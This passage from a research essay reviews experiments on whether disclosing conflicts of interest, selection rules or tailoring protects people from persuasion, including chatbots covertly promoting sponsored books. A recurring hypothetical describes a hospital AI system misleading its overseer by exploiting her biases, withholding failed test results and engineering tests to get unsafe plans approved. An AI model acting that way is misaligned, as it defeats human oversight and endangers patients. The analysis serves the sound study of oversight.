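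The note on the advice also left out most of what a perfect reasoner would want to know. It told listeners which way the adviser wanted to push them, but they never saw the pay schedule and had to guess how strong the incentive was. An adviser with a conflict earned more the further the estimate exceeded the truth, until the excess reached just over $5. That is about a quarter of the $20 range of jar values, and in Crawford and Sobel's model a stake that large is enough to stop all communication. The pay schedule doesn't match their model exactly, but a listener who knew it and expected pure self-interest would have given the advice almost no weight and relied on her own ten-second look.

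Ignoring the advice might have been a mistake anyway, because real advisers are often more honest than self-interest predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory tests of Crawford and Sobel's theory. Advisers revealed less when their interests diverged from the listener's, as the theory predicts, but they consistently revealed more than it predicts. A listener who assumes that her adviser is purely selfish would therefore discount the advice too much. To discount it by the right amount, she needs to know how much the adviser lets its stake influence its advice, and she can't learn that from a disclosure of the stake alone.

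Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) similarly argue in *The Limits of Transparency* that listeners need a mental model of how advisers behave under a conflict, and may ignore a disclosure if they don't have one. In one later experiment, people took a single piece of conflicted advice more or less at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. They gave it less weight when they could compare it with advice from an adviser without a conflict, but only when both advisers' incentives were disclosed, the conflicted advice was clearly biased and the two pieces of advice arrived together.

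Practice didn't obviously help either. In the last three rounds of the coin-jar experiment, listeners learned each jar's true value after guessing. They earned slightly less than before, but the difference was not significant, and three rounds may be too few to learn from.

Estimates of the discount also vary between experiments. In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore replaced the jars with local houses, whose prices people could judge better. The average advice rose from about $236,000 to $255,000 when advisers had to disclose their conflict, and Cain's dissertation reports that listeners discounted significantly more. But when Sunita Sah repeated this experiment in 2019, she found little or no evidence that disclosure changed how much listeners discounted or how accurate they were.

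Disclosing a stake can even make people follow bad advice more often. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers would receive a prize only if the person picked the worse draw. When these advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% of people followed the advice without disclosure and 81% with it, although those who read the disclosure trusted the advice less. They said that knowing what the adviser stood to gain made it more uncomfortable to refuse. An overseer may feel less awkward refusing an AI system, but the experiment did not test this because all the advisers were human.

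### What the model assumes about the overseer

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the stake is a single number, known to both sides, that measures how far the decision the adviser wants is from the one that is best for the listener. Real disclosures usually describe a payment instead. An investor who learns that her adviser earns a 2% commission still has to work out how far that would shift the recommendation. The hospital's overseer would face the same problem if she learned that the system earned a reward for every approval.

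The model also assumes that the listener makes no systematic errors. The adviser knows more than she does about the number, but it knows nothing about her mind that she doesn't. The coin-jar listeners removed only about half of the inflation in the advice, even though their advisers knew nothing about them personally. Suppose the hospital's system had learned from past conversations that this overseer always removes half of any exaggeration. To make her move 5 points more than is safe, it could exaggerate by 10 points, and to make her move 20 points more, by 40. Even if it disclosed exactly how many extra points it was aiming for, she would also need to know that her usual discount was too small and that the system was exploiting it.

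## Disclosing a stake to real users, with a chatbot that promoted sponsored books

The stake disclosure people see most often is the word "Sponsored" next to a product. A shopper learns from it that a seller paid to promote the product, but not how much the payment changed what she sees. On a search page she can skip the labelled items, but a chatbot also writes the descriptions, so it can describe every product in a way that favours the sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to Swissinfo, the company has promised to label them clearly and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers.

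Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a chatbot promotes sponsored books within its answers. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page. The others described what they wanted to a chatbot, which ran on one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got the five closest matches, one of which the software had marked at random as sponsored. The search page had the same proportion of sponsored books.

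There were five versions of the shop, with about 400 people in each:

| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | Put them first, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | Put them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | Chatbot pushed them strongly, under orders not to admit it | 61.2% | 17.9% |
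| Persuasion with labels | Chatbot pushed them strongly, after a warning and with "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | Chatbot pushed them while trying not to arouse suspicion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People picking at random would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Putting those books first made little difference, even in a chat. When the chatbot actively persuaded people, the share choosing a sponsored book was 34.4 percentage points higher than when it only put those books first. The warning and labels lowered that share by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

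After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and which books the chatbot or search page had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting anyone who had noticed no bias as zero. In the labelled version, only 39.9% of people reported any bias, although the researchers had warned all of them that the chatbot would promote some products. Those who did report it were usually right about the books (87.3%).

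The chatbot that had to hide its aim was less persuasive because it promoted sponsored books less strongly. Its descriptions were more similar in length, and it tied the sponsored book to the shopper's tastes less often. Its shoppers chose a sponsored book 14.8 percentage points less often than those who had the warning and labels. Having to avoid suspicion therefore reduced sponsored choices more than disclosure did.

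### Steering and harm

The software chose the sponsored books at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. The experiment therefore measures how far the chatbot steered people, not how much the steering harmed them. A shopper may still have been harmed if she would have liked one of the other four books better.

Salvi and his colleagues collected some indirect evidence on this by letting participants keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions. The researchers then explained the purpose of the experiment, pointed out the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions, by 3.2 points with chat placement and by a non-significant 1.2 points with the search page.

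After this explanation, 32% to 34% of the people whom the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their book, compared with 31.8% of those who had used the search page. So there is no sign that the steering left them with books they valued less. But most participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked, and people who care so little about a choice have little reason to resist persuasion.

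Testing whether persuasion harms people requires a choice in which one option is worse. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot had just as much influence when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. So the weak effect of the book labels can't be entirely because the sponsored books were as good as the others.

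### Influence outside the labelled book

Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers saw which books were sponsored but did not consider this when weighing the chatbot's advice. The screen labeled the sponsored books but did not disclose that the chatbot's arguments served the sponsor.

The conversations give some support to this idea. The researchers had three AI models classify the persuasive techniques in each book description, after checking their method against human judgments. When the chatbot was openly pushing sponsored books, its descriptions of them were 67 words longer on average and nearly always included praise. It also undermined the alternatives. Caveats and warnings were 55 percentage points more common in descriptions of unsponsored books, and flat, perfunctory writing was 42 points more common.

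These two ways of playing down the alternatives were the techniques most strongly associated with shoppers choosing the sponsored book. Linking that book to the shopper's tastes came third. Praise showed no clear association, perhaps because the chatbot used it almost every time. These are correlations, because the chatbot chose its techniques to suit each conversation. Some shoppers may have both invited more hedging and been easier to persuade.

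If the caveats did matter, a label on the sponsored book discloses only part of the influence. Suppose the hospital's system offers the overseer three plans, each of which she would rate 6 out of 10 from a neutral description. The system earns a reward if she picks plan A. It praises A until she rates it 8, and raises doubts about B and C until she rates them 4. It then discloses the reward. If she discounts all the praise, A drops back to 6 but still beats the other two by 2 points. To correct fully, she would also have to raise B and C back to 6, and a disclosure about A gives her no obvious reason to do that.

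Changing the format of a chatbot's answer might help more than adding a label. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve language models. The table might work by making the chatbot treat products more evenly. The researchers tested the models' answers, not the choices of human shoppers.

In the labelled version, the chatbot used almost the same techniques as in the unlabelled one, but it occasionally used the disclosure to promote the book by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality. The researchers had instructed it to push strongly in both versions, so the experiment can't show whether a persuader without that instruction would exaggerate more after a disclosure, as the coin-jar advisers did.

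The researchers also note that the labelled group reacted to the final explanation as strongly as the unlabelled groups. They take this to mean that people learned much more from the explanation than from the labels. The evidence for this is thin, since the fall in the labelled group came from 23 people who switched to the dollar and 3 who switched back to the book. The share also fell after chat placement, where the chatbot had described every book neutrally, so some of the reaction may have been to hearing that the experiment was about manipulation.

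Other explanations are possible. Participants were not asked whether they had seen the labels, so it is possible that some missed them. Others may have seen them but reported noticing no bias because they didn't consider openly labelled promotion to be bias. Or they may have taken the sponsorship into account and decided they wanted the book anyway.

Two other experiments bear on the researchers' explanation. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chat with an AI that tended to flatter its users and agree with them. Among 2,610 participants, banners describing this tendency slightly lowered trust in the AI and its perceived objectivity, but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice. Evidently, people can think less of an adviser without correcting for its influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026),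 an interface that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics did reduce the change in people's beliefs. This fits the idea that disclosures need to mark the arguments, though people whose beliefs change less don't necessarily end up with more accurate beliefs.

### A notice that cost people accurate information

The notice in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment disclosed a political slant in the chatbot itself rather than a payment, so it revealed partiality more than a stake. The strongest version made ChatGPT 28% less effective at correcting people's economic misconceptions, one of six being that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing.

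ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, so the notice gave people no reason to think the arguments they were about to hear were worse. Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. The strongest notice added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, such as his donations to Democrats or to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that research on the direction of AI bias was inconclusive.

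A listener who believed the notice should have discounted some arguments and given others more weight. Suppose a Republican supports rent control and has just read that ChatGPT leans left. If it argues against rent control, she has more reason to believe it because the argument runs against its supposed bias, much as the overseer could believe a low figure from a system with a stake in a high one. But DiGiuseppe and Robison accounted for whether a misconception fitted the person's party and found that the notices still reduced persuasion. People seem to have discounted the source without considering which way it was arguing.

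People who had read the strongest notice also trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general, were less willing to use one again to challenge their opinions, and were less keen on politicians using AI to learn about policy.

The experiment measured only the downside of this scepticism. ChatGPT never argued for a misconception, so we don't know how well the notice would have protected people from false claims. The measure of accuracy is also imperfect. The researchers let ChatGPT decide what the economists' consensus was on each topic, and some of the statements, such as the one that buying American makes the country wealthier, are debatable.

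### Why one notice changed more than the other

The two notices may have worked about equally well. The labels removed 5.7 of the 34.4 points that persuasion had added, or about 17%. The 95% confidence interval, adjusted for the number of comparisons, runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. A 28% cut would be a fall of about 10 points, which is well inside that range. With four of the five AI models, people chose sponsored books 3 to 14 points less often in the labelled version, but with GPT-5.2 they chose them 12 points more often. Each version had only about 80 people per model, so this could easily be chance, but it shows how uncertain the average is.

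The comparison is also weakened because Salvi and his colleagues did not assign people at random between the unlabelled and labelled versions. They ran the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled version in February, as parts of two separate studies. DiGiuseppe and Robison randomised all their groups together.

If the difference is real, hostility could explain it. A sponsor wants to sell a book, but the party notice described a chatbot biased against the reader's own side. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a milder notice stating that no AI system is perfectly neutral and that developers try to reduce bias. It had almost no effect (0.03 points on the 0-to-4 scale), which fits the idea that people respond only when they think the bias is against them. However, the milder notice was also reassuring, which could explain its small effect. The general warning in Orchinik and Rand's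 experiment, which mentioned manipulation, reduced persuasion without specifying whose side the AI was on.

DiGiuseppe and Robison think the party notice made people defend their political loyalties, because people who saw it argued back more. If so, the notice should have affected committed partisans most. They found no significant difference in its effect between strong and weak partisans, or between people who felt more and less hostile to the other party, though an experiment of this size could miss a modest difference.

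People sometimes do take a commercial motive into account. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a finding by Farmer and Harding that explicit signs of a profit motive can make people less willing to pay for products that an AI recommends than for those a human recommends.

The two experiments also measured different outcomes, one a position on a five-point scale and the other a choice of book. Someone who trusts ChatGPT's arguments slightly less can move slightly less on the scale, but a shopper who trusts the chatbot slightly less will still choose the sponsored book if they prefer it strongly enough to the others. Many shoppers could therefore have discounted the advice without changing their choice.

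They may also have had less knowledge or opinion of their own to rely on. The people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment already held the belief that ChatGPT argued against, so they could doubt its arguments and keep that belief. A shopper looking at five unfamiliar books had no prior opinion of them. She could see basic details such as a book's rating, but the researchers had asked participants not to look the books up online, and much of what she knew came from the chatbot. The choice between two funds may have been similar. The hospital's overseer would be in the shopper's position if she had to compare plans that only the system had described. A disclosure could make her doubt those descriptions, but she would need another source of information to replace them.

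## Disclosing technique, with selected evidence and announced defaults

A shopper who doubts a chatbot's description of a book still has to guess what a fair description would have contained. Technique disclosure could help, because she would learn how the chatbot chose what to tell her. But she might need more detail than the rule it used to choose.

Suppose the hospital's AI system runs tests on its plan for moving the patient records. Each test passes with probability 0.7 if the plan is safe and 0.4 if it is not. This time the overseer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the plan is safe, and the system shows her three passes.

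If she treats these as three ordinary tests, each pass multiplies her odds by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Three passes multiply them by 5.36, and she ends up at 84%.

Now suppose the system discloses how it picked the results. It shows three passes whenever it has at least three, and it withholds the other results. She then learns only that it had at least three passes. If it ran ten tests, an unsafe plan would produce fewer than three passes 16.7% of the time (0.6% for none, 4.0% for one and 12.1% for two), and so at least three 83.3% of the time. A safe plan would produce at least three 99.8% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.20, and she should put the probability that the plan is safe at 55%.

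| Tests the system ran | Chance of three or more passes if safe | Chance if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Where she should end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 6.4% | 5.36 | 84% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 2.64 | 73% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 83.3% | 1.20 | 55% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 99.6% | 1.00 | 50% |

So she needs to know both the system's rule and how much it held back. If she thinks five tests and ten tests are equally likely, her estimate should be 61%, which is too low if the system ran five and too high if it ran ten. She approves any plan above 60%, so if the system ran ten, she would approve a plan that she would have rejected had she known about all ten tests.

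Even if she knows the number of tests, she also needs to know the rule for choosing which results to show. Suppose she knows that the system ran ten tests, and it shows her three passes. If it picked the three at random, she should be at 84%. If it shows three passes whenever it can, she should be at 55%. If it shows every pass it has, the other seven tests must have failed. Each failure halves her odds, so she should be at 4%.

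### Filtered evidence

Yudkowsky (2007) makes this argument in the essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* He imagines a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports only that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

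Yudkowsky's other example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, only one of which hides a prize. The host opens another door, reveals an empty room and lets her switch. She should switch if the host always opens a door to an empty room, but stay if he opens a door only when she has picked the winning one, even though she sees the same empty room in both cases. Yudkowsky concludes that a listener should update on both the statement and the fact that this speaker, with this way of choosing what to say, made it.

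In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky describes how a listener's belief should move while someone lists the points in favour of a claim. It should rise with each point, because each one rules out the possibility that the speaker had fewer. It should fall sharply when he stops, because that rules out the possibility that he had more. The hospital example gives the sizes, if the system shows every pass it has, one at a time, and the overseer knows that it ran ten tests:

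| Passes so far | Her belief while more may come | Her belief once the system stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 4% |
| 5 | 72% | 34% |
| 7 | 92% | 86% |

A weak case can therefore count against the claim it supports. If the system shows three passes whenever it can but shows only two, the overseer knows that the other eight tests failed, and she should lower her estimate from 50% to 1%. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes the same point about the "backfire effect", in which people who hear arguments against a belief come to hold it more strongly. This response can be rational, although researchers usually treat it as irrational. If a listener expects her opponent to pick his best arguments, a poor one is evidence that he has nothing better.

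This reasoning is easy to abuse, and Yudkowsky warns against ignoring an unwelcome argument just because someone selected it. A person who already knows her own side's best arguments has no reason to think an opponent is hiding more of them, so she should give full weight to the fact he points out. Yudkowsky thinks selected evidence is most dangerous to someone who is hearing about an issue for the first time and from only one side. The overseer is often in that position, but three passes out of ten tests should still move her by 5 points.

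### Making silence costly

If the system can hide test results but cannot fake them, the overseer could also penalise it for hiding them. The economist Paul Milgrom analysed this approach in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In his model, a seller knows the quality of his product and can prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie.

Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5 and each value is equally likely. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, which is 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by proving it. That would leave only sellers with a 1, 2 or 3 among the silent, and buyers would lower their estimate to 2. Sellers with a 3 would then have a reason to speak, and once they did, so would sellers with a 2. Buyers could treat any seller who was still silent as having a 1.

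The overseer can use the same method if she knows that the system ran ten tests. She announces that she will count every test she does not see as a failure. The system then gains by showing every pass, so she learns exactly how many tests it passed. The system still has the same incentive to win her approval, but she loses none of its information, unlike the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model, who could not check anything.

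Milgrom and John Roberts developed the argument in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). A sceptical listener can make the persuader reveal the facts this way if she knows what it wants and which facts it could have shown her. The second condition is harder for the overseer to meet. Suppose the system shows her five passes and says that it ran only five tests. If that is true, she should be 94% confident in the plan. If it ran ten and the other five failed, she should be 34% confident. If five and ten tests were equally likely beforehand, and the system always shows every pass it has, she should be 56% confident. She would then reject the plan even if it had passed every test, because the system had no way to prove that it ran only five.

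Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition can help a less informed listener. If two persuaders want opposite decisions, each has a reason to reveal what the other is hiding. Yudkowsky describes courts as working on this theory, since either the prosecution or the defence will want to present any given piece of evidence. He thinks two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are two possible answers, but that many real problems have more.

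### What a fully known rule guarantees

Suppose the overseer did know everything about how the system gathered and reported its evidence. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow study a persuader who commits in advance to a rule for gathering and reporting evidence, and a listener who knows the rule.

The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" is a judge who believes 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be. The prosecutor must report whatever his investigation finds, but can choose how to investigate. His best design incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result then makes the defendant exactly 50% likely to be guilty in the judge's eyes, so she convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows only 30% are guilty.

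The judge reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. Any listener who knows the rule and updates correctly can always ignore the message, so she never does worse on average by using it. But she may not do any better. Here the prosecutor takes the whole benefit of the investigation by choosing one that is only just informative enough to change the judge's verdict.

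The hospital's system could do the same to an overseer who initially thinks a plan is 40% likely to be safe and approves any plan she rates above 60%. It could design a test that every safe plan passes, along with slightly under 44% of unsafe ones, and tell her exactly how the test works. A pass would raise her estimate to just over 60%. She would approve nearly two thirds of the system's plans instead of none, and about 40% of those she approved would be unsafe. Given how she weighs approving an unsafe plan against rejecting a safe one, she would be roughly as well off as if she had approved none.

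The guarantee also assumes that she updates correctly, and a persuader who can predict her errors can choose a rule that exploits them.

### How much people correct

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) gave 74 people a nearly complete technique disclosure and measured how well they used it. They estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and earned more for accurate answers. Each person saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed her all the remaining numbers on the side she had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to bring the total it showed her to three. If she had guessed "above", any number she did not see had to be 50, 70 or 90, or 70 on average. Participants could not start until they had correctly answered questions about how the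 computer chose which numbers to show.

In one round, people typically saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. Those four numbers average 130, but counting the two missing numbers as 70 each lowers the average to 110. The mean answer was 119. A comparison group of 38 people saw the same four numbers plus two 70s, and their mean answer was 110. So people could work out the average when all six numbers were on the screen.

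Across eight rounds, the group with missing numbers made about half of the necessary correction on average, but few individuals consistently corrected by half. Enke identified the rule that best fitted each person's answers, and for about 60% of people it was either full correction or none. Answers were noisy, and only about half of the participants followed any rule consistently, but 87% of those who did were at one extreme or the other. The coin-jar listeners also removed about half of the inflation on average, and they may have been similarly split. If overseers divide in the same way, a system that exaggerated to offset their average discount would badly mislead some of them and undersell its plan to others.

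Enke then tested whether people found the correction too hard or didn't think about the missing numbers. In one version, the computer withheld four of eight numbers at random, so there was no bias to work out and people only had to remember that the missing numbers would average 100. Many still averaged just the numbers on the screen. In another version, an on-screen reminder about the missing numbers cut the error by about half. Both results suggest that people often didn't think about the missing numbers at all. People who first completed six rounds and learned the correct answers did no better afterwards.

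Harder arithmetic made people forget the missing numbers more often. When every number was either 70 or 130, people left out only 13% of the correction on average. Enke then replaced the 130s with a mixture of values such as 104, 128 and 150. For people who had guessed "above", each missing number was still a 70, so the correction had not changed, but they left out another 20% to 30% of it, apparently because they were busy adding up what they could see. A long technical case for a plan would keep an overseer busy in the same way, and a persuader could write one for that purpose.

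The level of detail in a disclosure matters too. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) assigned each of 186 students a virtual urn in which 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls were red, all equally likely. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls from the urn and showed the student every red ball but only one in ten of the blue ones, and she guessed the share of red balls in the urn. Over the whole experiment, a student whose urn was 40% red would see about 20 red balls and three blue ones. Even a student whose urn was only 10% red would see about as many red balls as blue.

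| What students knew | Share of guesses at the highest value (60% red) | Correct share |
|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% | About 33% |
| That the computer hid some of the five balls | 53.1% | About 33% |
| Nothing about hidden balls | 56.6% | About 33% |

Students who knew the exact rule showed no sign of bias towards red. Those who knew only that some balls were hidden did little better than those who knew nothing, although they could count how many were missing in each round. They were just as confident as the students who knew the rule, and they grew more confident as the rounds went on. By the later rounds, many had seen far more red balls than a fair sample from any of the three urns would contain. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that people who don't know the rule find it too hard to think through all the possibilities, so they carry on as if the balls they see had not been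 selected.

Each group had only one session, so some of the difference could come from the sessions themselves. The figures are also group totals, which can look right even if many individuals guessed wrong. Still, a gap of more than 20 points is large and suggests that a vague disclosure such as "this system may present evidence selectively" would not let an overseer make the correction. That kind of warning did reduce persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, but people can resist an argument without knowing how strong it is.

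Enke's participants also knew the rule, yet on average they made only half the correction. The most likely reason is that the students with the urns had an easier calculation. They could see every red ball, so they only had to count them and divide by the number of draws. If so, the most useful disclosure would do some of the arithmetic for the overseer. Suppose the system tells her that it picked the best six results out of twenty, and each test has the same chances of passing as before. She still has to work out how strongly six passes suggest that the plan is safe. If the system tells her that even an unsafe plan would pass at least six of the twenty tests 87% of the time, she can see that the six passes are very weak evidence, provided she trusts the 87% figure.

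People also draw too little from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested Milgrom's argument with a game much like the example of the sellers. One player learned a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more for a high one. By Milgrom's argument, everyone with a number above 1 should reveal it, but players tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones. Guesses after a silence were too high on average, so players earned more by withholding low numbers, as those who did so expected. The guessers became more sceptical only after repeated feedback. This is more encouraging than Enke's result, perhaps because it is easy to learn that silence means a low number.

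A better-informed source could make this kind of mistake worse. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) had people play an investment game in which they could learn from other investors' results. Players neglected the selection in what they saw, and their errors were larger when the other investors were more sophisticated. A likely reason is that skilled investors turn down more of the bad projects, so their visible results are better than a typical project's. Similarly, a system that chose its evidence more skilfully would give an overseer who ignored the selection a more favourable view of its plan.

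### Announced defaults

Some techniques influence people without selecting any evidence. One is the default, the option a person gets unless she chooses another. If the hospital's approval form always arrived with "approve" already ticked, the tick would carry no information about the plan. Its likelihood ratio would be 1, so the overseer should ignore it. This should be the easiest case for technique disclosure, because once she knows that the form always arrives ticked, she has nothing further to estimate.

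Even so, announcing a default rarely weakens it. Bruns and colleagues (2018) set a default contribution to a climate protection fund and told people that it might influence them, that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, or both. None of these notices significantly reduced the default's effect. *Nudgeability* (De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, 2021) reviews this and similar experiments on nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any option. Disclosing that a nudge was present, what it was for or how it worked did not significantly lower its effect, whether people read the disclosure before or after they met the nudge.

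Disclosure can even strengthen a default, as Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) found in *Transparent by choice*. They asked people online to choose a research study to join from five groups sorted by length, with the 11-to-13-minute group already selected. Everyone would be paid for 11 minutes, however long the study took. Some people also read an explanation of why that group was selected, and were told either that the law required the explanation or that it was voluntary.

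| Notice | Kept the default, first experiment | Kept the default, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 37 of 61 (61%) | 24 of 54 (44%) |
| Explanation required by law | 38 of 67 (57%) | 31 of 59 (53%) |
| Voluntary explanation | 66 of 70 (94%) | 40 of 56 (71%) |

The legally required explanation made little difference to the share of people who kept the default, while the voluntary one increased it in both experiments. The contrast was exaggerated in the first experiment because the voluntary notice was in large type inside a brightly coloured frame. Afterwards, 42% of people who got the required notice could identify the default's purpose, compared with 89% of those who got the voluntary one. In the second experiment, the two notices were equally prominent, and about 80% of people understood each. The gap in the share who kept the default narrowed to 19 percentage points,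 with a margin of error of about 17 points.

Since the pay was fixed, a person who cared only about her time should have picked the shortest studies. The voluntary explanation moved people further from that choice. In earlier work, Paunov and colleagues had found that people considered whoever set the default more sincere when the explanation was voluntary. The explanation can therefore itself be persuasive. If the hospital's system volunteered that it had ticked "approve" in advance, the overseer might trust it more for its candour and leave the tick in place. The researchers caution that their default served a purpose people probably approved of, and that commercial or political defaults may work differently.

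A field experiment at a hospital in the Netherlands had a similar result with a much vaguer notice. Cheung, Gillebaart and colleagues (2019), in *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, moved the fruit at a take-away counter from the back to beside the till. Weekly sales rose from 90 pieces to 156. When they repeated this five weeks later with a sign that read "We help you make healthy choices", the counter sold 164. But these are totals for single weeks, and the sign did not mention the move.

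People who follow an announced default may not be making a mistake. De Ridder and her colleagues discuss the idea that people read a default as a recommendation from someone who knows more than they do. In one set of experiments, a default selection of university courses became more effective when students learned that the university administration had chosen it. If people follow defaults for that reason, a notice naming the source gives them relevant information, and some of the default's effect on their choices is justified. De Ridder and her colleagues also found that nudges generally fail to move people towards things they don't want. However, most of the experiments on disclosure used hypothetical choices, so a wrong answer had no consequences for the participants.

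It matters to the overseer whether the tick comes from someone with independent knowledge of the plan. If the system ticks "approve" on every form, she should not treat the tick as a recommendation. She also can't tell from her own decision whether she would have approved the plan without it. The hospital could avoid the problem by giving her a blank form, which would leave her nothing to correct for. Selected evidence is harder to deal with because she needs the system's evidence to judge the plan.

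### Lessons in persuasion tactics

Listeners could also learn about persuasion techniques without waiting for each persuader to disclose its own. The exercise that Fan and colleagues tested in 2026, in which people played a language model in training, taught some of these techniques. Participants saw examples of manipulative text, built persuasive messages about losing weight from appeals to authority and logic, and saw how a model can use emotion and personal details to persuade. The exercise took about 15 minutes.

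The 42% reduction in the odds of persuasion is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 65%. It is unclear whether participants had learned to recognise tactics. They rated their own understanding of AI more highly than the comparison group did, but neither those ratings nor trust in AI predicted who resisted. Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups.

The hotel task raises further doubts. The AI recommended certain hotels as "featured", and a separate analysis of its messages found that its most common tactics were presenting information in a biased way and appealing to scarcity. Yet people who had done the exercise rated it as more truthful than people who had not (6.2 versus 5.3 on a seven-point scale). If the exercise had taught them to spot these tactics, one might expect them to rate the AI as less truthful. Fan and colleagues instead take the higher rating as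 an encouraging sign that people could still tell ethical persuasion from unethical.

It is still uncertain whether the training made people more sceptical of sound arguments. Trained people also refused the charity more often, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise seems to build a general resistance to persuasion, whether legitimate or manipulative. But no money changed hands, and a person can accept everything a charity says and still refuse to donate, so the refusals don't necessarily show that trained people rejected a sound argument.

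Even a listener who had learned every tactic would know only what persuaders tend to do. She might recognise that the hospital's system had picked its best test results but not know whether it had picked them from five tests or twenty.

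## Disclosing that a message was fitted to the listener, with personality-matched political ads

A notice on a message can tell a listener that the persuader fitted that message to her, which a lesson in tactics can't do. This is the most basic form of listener-model disclosure, because it reveals that the persuader used beliefs about her but not what those beliefs are.

Carrella and colleagues tested a notice of this kind on political ads. They started with 1,552 ads that ran on Facebook in the UK between December 2019 and December 2021. They used a language model to score how much each ad's text would appeal to people high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait that describes how much someone seeks out new experiences over the familiar and traditional. They then recruited people from the top and bottom 30% on this trait, so that it was clear which ads matched whom.

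Each participant read 15 ads without pictures or the advertiser's name. Ten matched her level of openness and five did not. The software picked five of the matched ads at random and covered each with a pop-up that stayed until she closed it. In the second and third studies, she read in the pop-up that the ad seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you", probably as a result of psychological microtargeting. She rated every ad by marking on a 5-point scale how much she agreed with statements such as "Overall, I like this ad".

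| Study | People | Unmatched ads | Matched ads | Matched ads with pop-up | Estimated effect of the pop-up (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 | −0.026 (−0.097 to 0.044) |
| Second | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 | −0.033 (−0.106 to 0.039) |
| Third | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 | −0.063 (−0.126 to −0.001) |

People rated matched ads significantly higher in all three studies. The pop-up made a statistically significant difference only in the third study, and barely (p = 0.046).

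### How much of the advantage the pop-up removed

Carrella and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did for their identity label. Carrella's team treated any effect smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, and the 90% confidence intervals from all three studies fell within that limit. They concluded that the pop-up had no practical effect.

However, the researchers had not planned these tests in advance, and they used their software's default limit for a negligible effect, a tenth of the standard deviation of the ratings. That limit is large compared with the effect of matching, which the pop-up was supposed to counteract. Matching raised ratings by an estimated 0.215 points in the first study, 0.149 in the second and 0.171 in the third. A pop-up that lowered ratings by 0.126 points would have cancelled 59% to 85% of that increase and still have counted as negligible.

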